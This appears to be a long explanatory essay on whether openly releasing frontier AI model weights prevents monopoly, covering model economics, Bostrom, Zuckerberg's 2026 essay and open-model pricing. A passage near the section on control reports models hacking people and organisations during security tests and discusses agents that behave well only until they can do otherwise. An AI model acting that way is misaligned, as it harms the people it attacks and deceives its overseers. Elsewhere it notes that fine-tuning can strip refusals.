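# The anti-monopoly argument for releasing frontier AI model weights openly

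## Model weights, open release and three kinds of dominance

The anti-monopoly argument for open release is that one company or government is less likely to end up controlling AI if developers publish their most advanced models for anyone to download. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has made this argument, as have many people who come to AI from open-source software. Critics reply that a published model also reaches criminals and hostile states, and that nobody can take it back. A published model is a computer file, and both arguments depend partly on what that file contains and what it takes to use it.

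### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units arranged in layers, with connections running from one layer to the next. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight.

Training sets the weights. The developer runs a huge number of examples through the network, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is slightly better. Everything the finished model can do is stored in the weights, and nobody writes those abilities in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The money pays for data, specialised staff and computing capacity, or "compute", which mostly means specialised chips.

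Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The network takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses its weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. The weights don't change during inference. The developer pays most of the cost of training before the model has any users, while inference costs money every time someone asks a question.

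The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, fit on an ordinary external hard disk, but running the model takes much more hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format, which comes to 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the machine must keep all of them available. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends linking 64 or more AI chips.

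The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in capability less to bigger models and increasingly to refinements after the main training run and extra compute at the time of use. The downloaded weights include the refinements, but users must supply the extra compute themselves, so someone without much hardware may get rather less out of a model than its published test scores suggest.

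### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Because the weights are not usable on their own, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) specifies in its definition that a release should also include the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it. A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and any outsiders the developer allows to use the model do so through a website or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another and receive responses).

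The practical differences between open and closed models result from who controls the copy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists three places where a downloader can run an open model: on their own machines, on rented cloud servers, or with a company that specialises in hosting models. If they use their own machines, no data leaves the building, which matters a lot to a hospital or a bank, and the developer doesn't see what they use the model for. They can also keep the model permanently, because nobody can delete their copy remotely. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and customers who have built something on one then have to switch.

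Researchers who download the weights can also trace the model's calculation layer by layer and read the probability of every possible next token, while a customer of a closed model sees only what the company chooses to return. They can alter the model too, most often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning might teach the model Thai or a firm's own paperwork, or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The difference in fine-tuning is one of degree, since some closed developers sell it too. As of January 2024, OpenAI offered it for GPT-3.5, on its own terms and within the limits of its own tools.

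The freedom to resell access bears most directly on monopoly, but K3's licence limits it. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged exactly what Moonshot charged. Under the licence, a business that sells access to models, and whose total revenue including affiliates passes $20 million over twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Any large cloud company far exceeds that threshold, so the firms best placed to undercut Moonshot on its own model need its permission to try. Kapoor and colleagues are right that a licence does little to stop a malicious user, but it is more likely to constrain a listed company with a legal department.

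### Open-weight, open-source and distilled models

Most of these models are not open source, though people often call them that. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires developers to release the weights, the code used to prepare the data and run the training, and all the training data they can legally share. When volunteers checked models against the definition, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit groups, passed. Llama 2 from Meta, Grok from Elon Musk's xAI and Mixtral from the French company Mistral failed because they lacked required components or had restrictive legal terms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open AI, later reviewed sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that included the data recipe the definition requires.

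Some releases include more than the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six language models along with their training data, code, logs and intermediate versions, so that others can in principle reproduce them. Someone who has only the weights can use and adapt the finished model, but can't reproduce it and still depends on the developer for the next one.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This doesn't require the strong model's weights, so a developer can also distill a closed model that customers pay to use. Any claim that closed developers hold a lasting lead therefore depends partly on how well distillation works and how much it costs. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, treats the question as unresolved.

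The lead in question is at the frontier, the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given date. Developers often test models for months before selling them, and may never sell some, so the public frontier (the best that outsiders can use) can be lower than the true one. Almost every published comparison of open and closed models measures the public frontier.

### From Llama to Kimi K3

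OpenAI published the weights of its first language model, released the second in stages out of concern about misuse, and kept the third closed. Much of the industry then kept its models closed too. Open release on a large scale came from Meta. As Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Meta announced a model named Llama on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. Someone leaked them on 3 March. Meta at first tried to have the copies removed, then on 18 July released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Llama 2 was far behind the best models. On a composite of four tests in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, with the era's top result on each test set to 100, the largest Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Mistral in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China followed with their own open models. On 20 January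 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, and which DeepSeek said had cost very little to train. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value between 24 and 27 January. Taboga interprets the fall as investors deciding that the world might need fewer chips, but warns that other news was moving prices that week and that DeepSeek's cost figures were mostly self-reported.

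Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The company conceded that K3 trailed two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that demand outran Moonshot's computing capacity so quickly that the company stopped taking new subscriptions within days. In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on one widely used index. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), this was the closest an open-weight model had come to the top. By 3 December the closed developers had advanced again. On an index built for comparisons over time, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives scores of 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the closed leader, 337 for K3.1 Pro, and 323 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American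 open-weight model, which was then two days old. The strongest public models are therefore closed, and the strongest open one is Chinese. In August, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

### Three kinds of dominance

People in this debate use "monopoly" to conflate three worries: a firm's power over its customers, a firm's power over society at large, and a state's power over its citizens or over other states.

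A firm has market power when it can hold prices above the competitive level without losing most of its customers. In January 2025, OpenAI's list price for o1-preview was $60 per million output tokens, and DeepSeek's for R1 was $2.19. The gap alone doesn't prove that OpenAI was overcharging, since its costs may have been higher. But Taboga points out that because anyone could host R1, the cost of renting chips limited its price, and no single seller, including DeepSeek, could set it. By February, customers who had felt stuck with OpenAI in December had an alternative.

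A laboratory can hold power over society without having any customers. If one laboratory had a model far better than anyone else's at finding flaws in software and kept it in-house, it would overcharge nobody, but it could decide whose systems get repaired first and whose stay exposed. This example is hypothetical, though AI agents can already find such flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models might enable serious misuse if released openly and that others might "concentrate large amounts of power" if kept closed.

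Kapoor and colleagues raise a case that falls between power over customers and power over society. Closed developers alone decide what their models will and won't say, and those decisions affect public life more as more people get their information through the models. This influence depends more on how widely a model is used than on whether it is better than all others, though. Several closed companies with different policies would also dilute it.

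Dominance by one state over another is a separate problem. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China in an attempt to hold back China's AI development. In the months after an October 2023 White House order on AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that open weights could weaken these restrictions, because adapting a downloaded model takes far less compute than training it did. The concern then was that Chinese developers would build on American weights. A Chinese model now leads among open-weight models, so American developers can also come to depend on Chinese weights.

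Evidence about one of these kinds of power doesn't settle questions about the others. R1's price is good evidence about market power in early 2025, but it is no evidence of what any laboratory was running privately at the time. A company could face fierce competition on everything it sells and still have an unreleased ability that no rival can match. It is also not obvious whether a plentiful supply of cheap models strengthens or weakens governments. Citizens and small countries can download them, but so can a security ministry, which could fine-tune one to sift private messages and run it on its own servers, where the developer could neither monitor it nor switch it off.

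## The argument that open weights keep power balanced

Most people who want developers to publish frontier weights argue from the balance of power. They don't trust any company or government to hold the strongest AI alone, however good its intentions. They expect that if many people hold similar models, each will limit what the others can get away with. Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

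1. Advanced AI gives whoever controls it power over other people.
2. When developers keep their weights to themselves, that power gathers in the hands of a few companies and the governments with authority over them.
3. Publishing the weights gives many others comparable capability.
4. Those others then check the strongest, by competing with it, defending themselves against it or exposing what it does.

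Different evidence bears on each premise. What models can do in hacking or research shows whether AI confers much power. Closed developers' prices, and how easily their customers can leave, show whether closed control concentrates power. The premise about comparable capability depends on lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of capability and the first open-weight model reaching it. It also depends on who has the chips and staff to use the weights, and on whether developers keep publishing them. For the final premise, a fall in prices after a release is good evidence that rivals are constraining the sellers. But criminals can get the same weights, so the record of misuse is also relevant to this premise.

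Many critics agree that a single owner of very advanced AI would be dangerous. They mostly dispute the claims that releasing weights gives others comparable capability and that these new holders will keep the strongest actors in check.

### OpenAI's founders and an early reply

OpenAI began with this argument. Its founders announced the non-profit on 11 December 2015, with $1 billion in pledges. The version on OpenAI's website states their belief that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). In the copy that Conn (2015) posted in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the announcement, the second phrase ends with "as is possible safely". The founders said they would encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, but made no promise about weights.

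Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) replied six days later. It quotes Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI with Sam Altman, as saying that "many AIs" would probably be better than a small number. The essay argues that this depends on how fast AI improves. If AI moves slowly from below human ability to above it, the world will probably end up with many roughly equal systems, and people will have time to adjust them. The main worry would then be who controls them, and OpenAI's plan would make sense. But the author expected a much faster jump, to systems that people could hardly control without preparing beforehand, and sharing the technology widely would do little to help with that.

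### Bostrom on monopoly and racing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, knew of no earlier academic work on the question. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) defines openness as promptly releasing source code and freely publishing algorithms and research ideas. The definition doesn't include weights, but most of the analysis also applies to them. It applies more strongly because anyone who downloads weights avoids the cost of training. But weights alone, unlike published methods, don't show a rival how to build the next model, so in that respect the analysis applies less strongly.

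Bostrom largely agrees with Musk about monopoly. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data. More developers can then work near the state of the art, and each is less likely to get far enough ahead to keep the benefits for itself. But influence over the future would then follow existing wealth and political power more closely, because money buys computing power. If algorithms weren't shared, a small, obscure team might gain an advantage by stumbling on a breakthrough.

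Advocates rarely mention an exception. If the world already has plenty of hardware and lacks only one last idea, openness improves a small group's odds of gaining control of the future. When everyone works in secret, each team has to make every discovery itself, so a team's chance of winning rises faster than its size. When everyone shares, a team needs only to add the last idea to what everyone already knows, so its chance rises roughly in proportion to its size.

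Bostrom sees a tighter race as the main drawback of openness. If a safety measure takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works, a developer with a long lead can take that time, but one with rivals just behind would hand the lead to someone less careful. A measure that makes the system run a hundred times slower creates the same problem. With enough competitors near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

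Spreading capability is also risky if some technology makes attack much cheaper than defence. Bostrom's example is an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and prohibitively expensive to guard against. He gives no figures, but if each person able to make it independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing it in a given year, the chance of a release that year would be about 1% with ten such people and about 63% with a thousand.

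Bostrom tentatively concludes that more openness is probably good in the near term. But just before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, he thinks openness probably raises the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe through its effect on the race between developers. A developer could in principle get the best of both by starting open and closing later. But a developer that keeps this option hasn't credibly committed to sharing anything, which undermines one of the main reasons for openness, the hope of preventing monopoly. OpenAI did close later, and Meta has since wavered on openness.

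### Meta's 2024 essay and the industry letter of July 2026

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applied the argument to weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published in July 2024 alongside the Llama 3.1 models. He wrote that open source would give more people the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies. On safety, he argued that if everyone has models of about the same generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater compute to hold off bad actors who have less. This is not a balance among equals, since it relies on the institutions staying stronger than the people they police.

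A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg was more guarded, writing that the risks of superintelligence meant Meta might have to be careful about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

In July 2026, while a possible American ban on Chinese models was under discussion, 25 companies and organisations signed a letter published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it on 24 July in his first post on X. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that these three would gain most from a crackdown. The number of signatories then grew to 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development*, and to more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's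 copy of the letter. By then OpenAI, Google and Amazon had joined, but Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei disputes the letter's argument, had not.

The signatories' case is mainly economic. They write that open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications, which lowers costs and lets customers avoid depending on one provider. They also argue on security grounds that a few closed models would be "single points of failure" that attackers can breach and that may fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are difficult to trace.

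The letter also calls for the government to expand access to compute for startups and researchers, which would hardly be necessary if open weights were enough. Nothing in the letter depends on superintelligence, and its claims about prices and lock-in concern only models already on the market.

### Zuckerberg's three thought experiments

Zuckerberg made a much larger claim in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. A shorter version had already appeared in the Wall Street Journal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He told Axios in an interview (*Zuckerberg*) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks other people discuss.

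He argues that because people disagree about values, any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others' and so couldn't be benevolent to everyone, however well its makers designed it. He therefore wants safety to come from people and institutions with competing interests checking one another, which they can do only if they all have superintelligence. The conclusion suits Meta commercially, though PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", the company's main source of revenue. On the same day, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a personal computer, and promised to do the same for a version of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2.

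Zuckerberg makes the argument mainly through three thought experiments. In the first, only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, and wins in court even when in the wrong. If everyone has such a lawyer, courts reach fairer results than they do today, when one side can often afford better representation. In the second, only one person has superintelligence in cybersecurity, and could probably break into almost any system. If everyone has it, people use it to find and repair the weaknesses. In the third, a single business with superintelligence outcompetes all the others. If everyone has it, the economy becomes more dynamic and more people prosper.

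Each experiment compares one holder with universal access, and almost anyone would choose universal access. But open release would more likely lead to a third situation, in which everyone can get the model but some people can do far more with it than others.

### Wide access and comparable strength

Suppose a tenant sues a large landlord and both use the same superintelligent AI lawyer. The tenant has a free allowance, while the landlord pays to run thousands of copies that search every document and contest every motion. Because a lawsuit is a contest, the landlord's extra effort can cancel out what the tenant gained. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly expects something like this, with endless motions and demands for evidence, higher costs for both sides, and the same winner as before.

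That seems too pessimistic for simple cases. A tenant with a sound claim but no lawyer might well win with a competent one, and the landlord's thousandth copy may find nothing that the tenth missed. Giving everyone a decent minimum goes a long way towards evening up the contest if extra capability soon stops adding much value, but won't help much otherwise.

Universal access gives the models to cyberattackers too. Daly points out that attackers pick the time and the target, while defenders have to protect everything all the time. Zuckerberg answers that defenders will have more compute and sometimes better models. He also wants developers to give the government early access to partly trained versions of new models, so that engineers can repair critical systems before the public release. These are reasonable precautions, but they work by giving defenders more than everyone else gets, and the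 thought experiment was supposed to show that universal access alone makes systems safer.

A model that every firm can use gives no firm an advantage, so success depends on whatever is still scarce, such as capital, customers, data and compute. Bostrom makes the same point about shared algorithms. Zuckerberg plans for Meta to offer free versions to billions of people and to sell extra compute by auction, which he says guarantees the lowest possible price. An auction may well be efficient, but as Daly notes, it allocates compute to whoever pays most.

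Much of the distribution Zuckerberg describes would come through personal agents supplied by Meta, not through open release. The people using them would be customers, who couldn't keep or alter a copy of the model as people who download open weights can. Daly compares this to giving everyone a terminal connected to the king's computer. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* similarly distinguishes between getting an agent from a large platform and having personal control over AI. On this point, the argument for open weights is stronger than the argument for Meta's main product.

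Power can stay balanced without being equal. A rival with a slightly worse model can still take a company's customers, and several weaker parties can restrain a stronger one if they act together. But the gap has to stay small enough for resistance to work, and Zuckerberg himself describes how it might not. He writes that an AI system that can improve itself might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. At that ratio, a system running on about 1% of the world's compute would match everyone else combined, and weights that the public downloaded before the breakthrough would be of little use against it. He proposes that Meta, other frontier laboratories and cloud companies build enough compute to keep up with any such system while devoting most of their capacity to people's own goals. The public would then have to trust a few large companies to keep to that plan.

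Zuckerberg's model for this balance of power is democratic government, but citizens restrain a government through elections, courts and laws that bind the stronger side, not by matching its army. Bostrom doubted that a balance among competing AIs would last long without a state powerful enough to regulate them. He compared the likely position of humans in such a world to that of the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, which hoped to stay safe by attaching themselves to whichever strong state was winning.

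### Regulation, audits and public provision

In the thought experiments, the only remedy for one person's dominance is to give everyone else the same technology. Daly calls this a false choice. Governments could regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits, make companies liable for harm from their products, enforce existing privacy law and pay for public research, none of which involves entrusting the world to one benevolent AI. Some of these measures would also address problems that open weights don't. For example, an auditor with the right to inspect a laboratory might discover a powerful model that the company was keeping for itself, which publishing another company's weights would not reveal.

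Zuckerberg offers one institutional check. Meta's independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Daly objects that Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, and therefore who sits on the board.

Advocates of openness reply that the alternatives only move power elsewhere. A licensing system, for example, lets officials decide who may build AI, and Chatham House warned in 2024 that licensing risked leaving development to the major companies.

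Laboratories can also end up making rules for everyone else. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes a policy under which Anthropic's product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski is troubled that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make.

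Safety regulation could have a similar effect. In July 2026, employees of AI companies organised a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development and drew more than 1,300 signatures. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the leading companies could become indispensable to writing the rules meant to restrain them. Scott also criticises the open-weights letter, arguing that spreading customisable models through the economy leaves corporate power in place too.

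This reply works well against licensing but is less convincing against liability, which doesn't require anyone to choose which companies may operate. Open weights do have one advantage over every measure on Daly's list. A regulator under the industry's influence can stop enforcing a rule, but it can't recall copies people already have. This protects only past releases, because a company still decides whether to publish its next model, and a government may have a say too. Zuckerberg's own proposals would also bring AI laboratories closer to the government, since they would lend it technical staff and help law enforcement identify people who misuse their systems.

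Many people who favour open models don't see the choice as either-or. Chatham House wanted open-source AI together with proportional regulation and public investment. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic funding and frontier-scale compute, while admitting that it wouldn't match the largest laboratories' budgets.

Others separate the principle from the company promoting it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but said that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open. The full headline of Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) adds that he is the last person anyone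 should trust to deliver it. The false-choice objection has little force against people who treat open weights as one measure among several, but it does count against anyone who goes straight from "a few companies shouldn't have this much power" to "publish the weights".

### Whether people control the systems they hold

The argument so far assumes that whoever holds an AI system also controls it. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of how people distribute power, when the more urgent question is whether they can control the systems at all. It cites recent cases in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hacked people and organisations during routine security tests. If developers can't reliably confine a model in their own tests, it is hard to see why giving more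 people copies would bring it under control. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, made much the same objection to The Philadelphia Inquirer and added that Meta's own models had been involved in such incidents.

Zuckerberg wants many agents, each aligned with its owner's goals, to compete and keep one another in check. On this view, the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself, because then no other system can check it. He also argues that people won't trust agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, developers must have solved alignment. Daly finds this circular, and notes that billions of people used Facebook. Users would soon notice an agent that handled their email badly, but they would have much more trouble noticing one that behaved well only until it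 had a chance to do something else.

Bostrom had already considered whether many AIs would be safer than one, and found the idea "quite problematic" as an argument for openness. Competition among AIs doesn't ensure that any of them acts in the interests of humans. He compares this to competition among modern humans, which did little for the other human-like species that once shared the planet. AIs built from the same template might also share the same flaw, and openness makes a common template more likely. This concern applies to open weights, since thousands of models fine-tuned from one release could all inherit the original's flaws.

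On the other hand, Bostrom thought outsiders could help with safety. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about their systems' capabilities but much less about their safety, so they can more easily fool themselves about the latter. Independent researchers might correct that bias, and they can examine a model more thoroughly if they have its weights. Their findings are only useful if developers have time to act on them. Bostrom imagined control work that took six months, whereas Zuckerberg argues that any policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. His own vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, was among the AI company employees who, according to Platformer, signed a July statement calling on the US government to develop a framework for slowing AI development.

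## How open models limit prices and lock-in

A developer pays the large cost of training a model once, and each additional request costs very little to answer. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that this pushes the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, where one seller can supply everybody more cheaply than several could.

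Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and one cent per request to run. (Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost over $100 million.) A company that sells a billion requests has to charge 11 cents per request to break even, while one that sells 100 billion needs to charge only 1.1 cents. A newcomer must therefore lose money until it grows, or be much better from the start. A single producer would save society money, because rivals who train similar models pay for the same work several times. But it would also have a lot of freedom to set prices.

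Scarce engineers, data and computing power raise the barrier further. All three are easier to get for developers building weaker models, so Vipra and Korinek expected a few firms to set prices at the frontier and many to compete behind it. The supply side has developed roughly that way. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales through OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. By December 2025 they had counted 75 developers of open models and only ten of closed ones, with no new closed developer since April. (Three of the four authors work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.) Vipra and Korinek's 2023 analysis is dated in one respect, because running costs matter more now that newer models use more compute on each answer.

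### Many sellers of the same model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can sell access to the model without having paid to train it. Competition among these hosts then keeps the price close to the cost of chips, electricity and staff plus a normal profit, as happened with DeepSeek's R1.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tracked prices and use on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Weighted by use, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23. Customers could buy DeepSeek-V3 from 16 hosts, but GPT-5 only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Five providers sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, an open-source organisation, but Demirer and colleagues found a similar price gap, with open models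 costing about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. They also counted 90 hosting companies by December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024.

Releasing a model's weights openly doesn't guarantee that many companies will host it. In late 2025, 137 of the open models on OpenRouter had one host and only 14 had ten or more. Even where several companies hosted the same model, their prices varied widely, partly because faster hosts charged more. A licence can keep competitors out, as Kimi K3's does with large cloud companies. The saving from using an open model is also smaller at the top of the market. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model's price at 60% of the leading closed model's and 30% of Claude Fable 5's.

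Open models can also become more expensive. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times those of the day before, which Mozilla recorded as the first rise in an open model's list price. If other hosts can run the same weights for less, DeepSeek's customers can switch to them. If no host can, the old price was probably below cost and unlikely to last. Open weights therefore protect customers from a large mark-up but not from the cost of computing.

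### The ceiling on a closed model's price

Cheap open models can also limit what closed developers charge. Suppose a closed model's work on some task is worth $40 to a customer, while an open model's work on the same task is worth $35 and costs $3. The open model leaves the customer $32 better off. To match that, the closed developer can charge at most $8, which is the open model's $3 price plus the $5 of extra value the closed model provides. With no rival, the closed developer could charge up to $40.

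The customer need not ever use the open model for this to work, as long as the seller believes that they could. But the limit loosens as the open model gets worse at the task:

| Value of the open model's work | Closed model's advantage | Most the closed seller can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $35 | $5 | $8 |
| $20 | $20 | $23 |
| $5 | $35 | $38 |
| $0 (it can't do the task) | $40 | $40 |

If the open model's work is worth less than the $3 it costs, nobody would buy it, and it would no longer limit the price of closed models. How well open models protect customers therefore depends on how far they trail closed ones, which will differ from task to task.

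Switching costs also raise the price ceiling. If moving to the open model means rewriting software and retesting everything, at a cost equivalent to $4 per task, the closed seller in the first row can charge $12.

A seller usually posts one price for everyone. Suppose half its customers have easy tasks and will pay at most $8, and half have hard tasks and will pay at most $38. Charging $38 and losing the customers with easy tasks brings in more revenue than charging $8 and keeping everyone. A good open model might therefore have no visible effect on the price of the best closed model, even as many customers leave for something cheaper. The closed company may try to win them back with a smaller, cheaper model of its own.

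### Falling prices for old capabilities, steady prices for new ones

Closed developers rarely change their models' prices. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, a closed model's price had a 0.9% chance of changing in a given week, compared with 10.5% for an open model's. Closed developers also tend to charge the same for a new version as for the previous one, as with Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Customers on OpenRouter paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025.

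Customers got far more for their money. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the lowest price of a model at GPT-4's level fell about a thousandfold in two years, while Mozilla estimates a fall of about 60-fold in 45 months. Part of the difference may be that Mozilla blends input and output prices, while Demirer and colleagues use input prices alone. On either estimate, a customer who is satisfied with the capability of a few years ago now pays very little for it.

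It is harder to say how much of this fall is due to open models. According to Business Standard (2026), Mozilla gives them much of the credit, arguing that Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models pushed prices down sharply in 2024 and forced the rest of the market to respond. That is plausible, but Mozilla campaigns for open AI. Better chips, more efficient software and rivalry among the closed companies would also have lowered prices anyway. Nagle and Yue say only that cheap open models "likely" hold down closed prices. They can't rule out predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out rivals and then raises prices.

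Nagle and Yue also simulated what would happen if open models vanished and everyone using one moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending rose by only 1.0% to 3.5%, partly because closed companies already sold cheap small models. But the simulation holds closed prices fixed. Those small models may be cheap because open ones exist, and if so, their prices would rise without that competition. To measure how much open models limit prices, researchers would need to know what closed companies would charge without them, which nobody has observed.

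Some evidence suggests that customers at the top of the market don't see different developers' models as close substitutes. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it mostly took business from older Sonnet models. *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, MIT FutureTech's summary of a workshop of economists, describes this as the usual pattern and says that demand for a new model rarely comes from another developer's customers. If customers barely move between Anthropic and Google when one of them releases a better model, a somewhat weaker open model probably doesn't put much pressure on the newest closed ones.

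Share prices might have offered a separate test. If investors expected open releases to reduce closed developers' profits, shares in companies with a large stake in closed AI should have done worse around those releases. Björkegren examined 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. In 2023 and 2024, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta all did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of the differences could easily have been due to chance. Over the full period, Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most to lose, were not publicly traded in those years.

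Björkegren's clearer result concerns government debt. The yield on 30-year US Treasury bonds, which is the annual return investors get at the current price, fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points between 15 trading days before a closed model's release and 15 trading days after it. For open models, it rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points over the same period. Perhaps investors expect open models to lead more firms to borrow and invest. Björkegren also considers that they may expect faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe, or that the release dates coincided with other news. With 47 releases and so many possible explanations, the study provides almost no evidence on whether open models restrain prices.

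### Heavy use and little revenue

In Nagle and Yue's data, open models accounted for about 21% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter and about 4% of the revenue. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic earned $2.7 million through the site, while DeepSeek, the highest-earning open developer, earned $76,000.

Lower prices explain most of this gap. Over the period, open models cost about 16% as much as closed ones. If 21 of every 100 tokens sell at 16% of the price of the other 79, they bring in about 4% of the revenue. At the same relative price, open models could process 60% of all tokens and still earn only 19% of the revenue. Low revenue is to be expected even when open models succeed, because their main attraction is that nobody can charge much for them, but it leaves unclear who will pay to train the next one.

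In July 2026 Mozilla announced that open models had roughly a third of real-world use and 4% of revenue, but the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report for 20% of use and 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's figures match what Nagle and Yue measured in mid-2025. Mozilla's announcement seems to combine the 2025 revenue figure with a later, higher figure for use. At 2025's relative prices, a third of use would have earned about 7% of revenue.

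OpenRouter's traffic is also an unrepresentative sample. It handles about 1% of the market, and its data cover only requests that customers route through it. That excludes ChatGPT subscriptions, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and models that people run on their own machines. As Nagle told MIT Sloan, it attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, since the service is designed to make swapping easy. The share of its traffic going to open models also changes quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that it rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Use of open models has since risen sharply. Quartz (2026) reported that US companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in every week since 8 February. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google in the number of requests, ending Google's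 51 weeks at the top.

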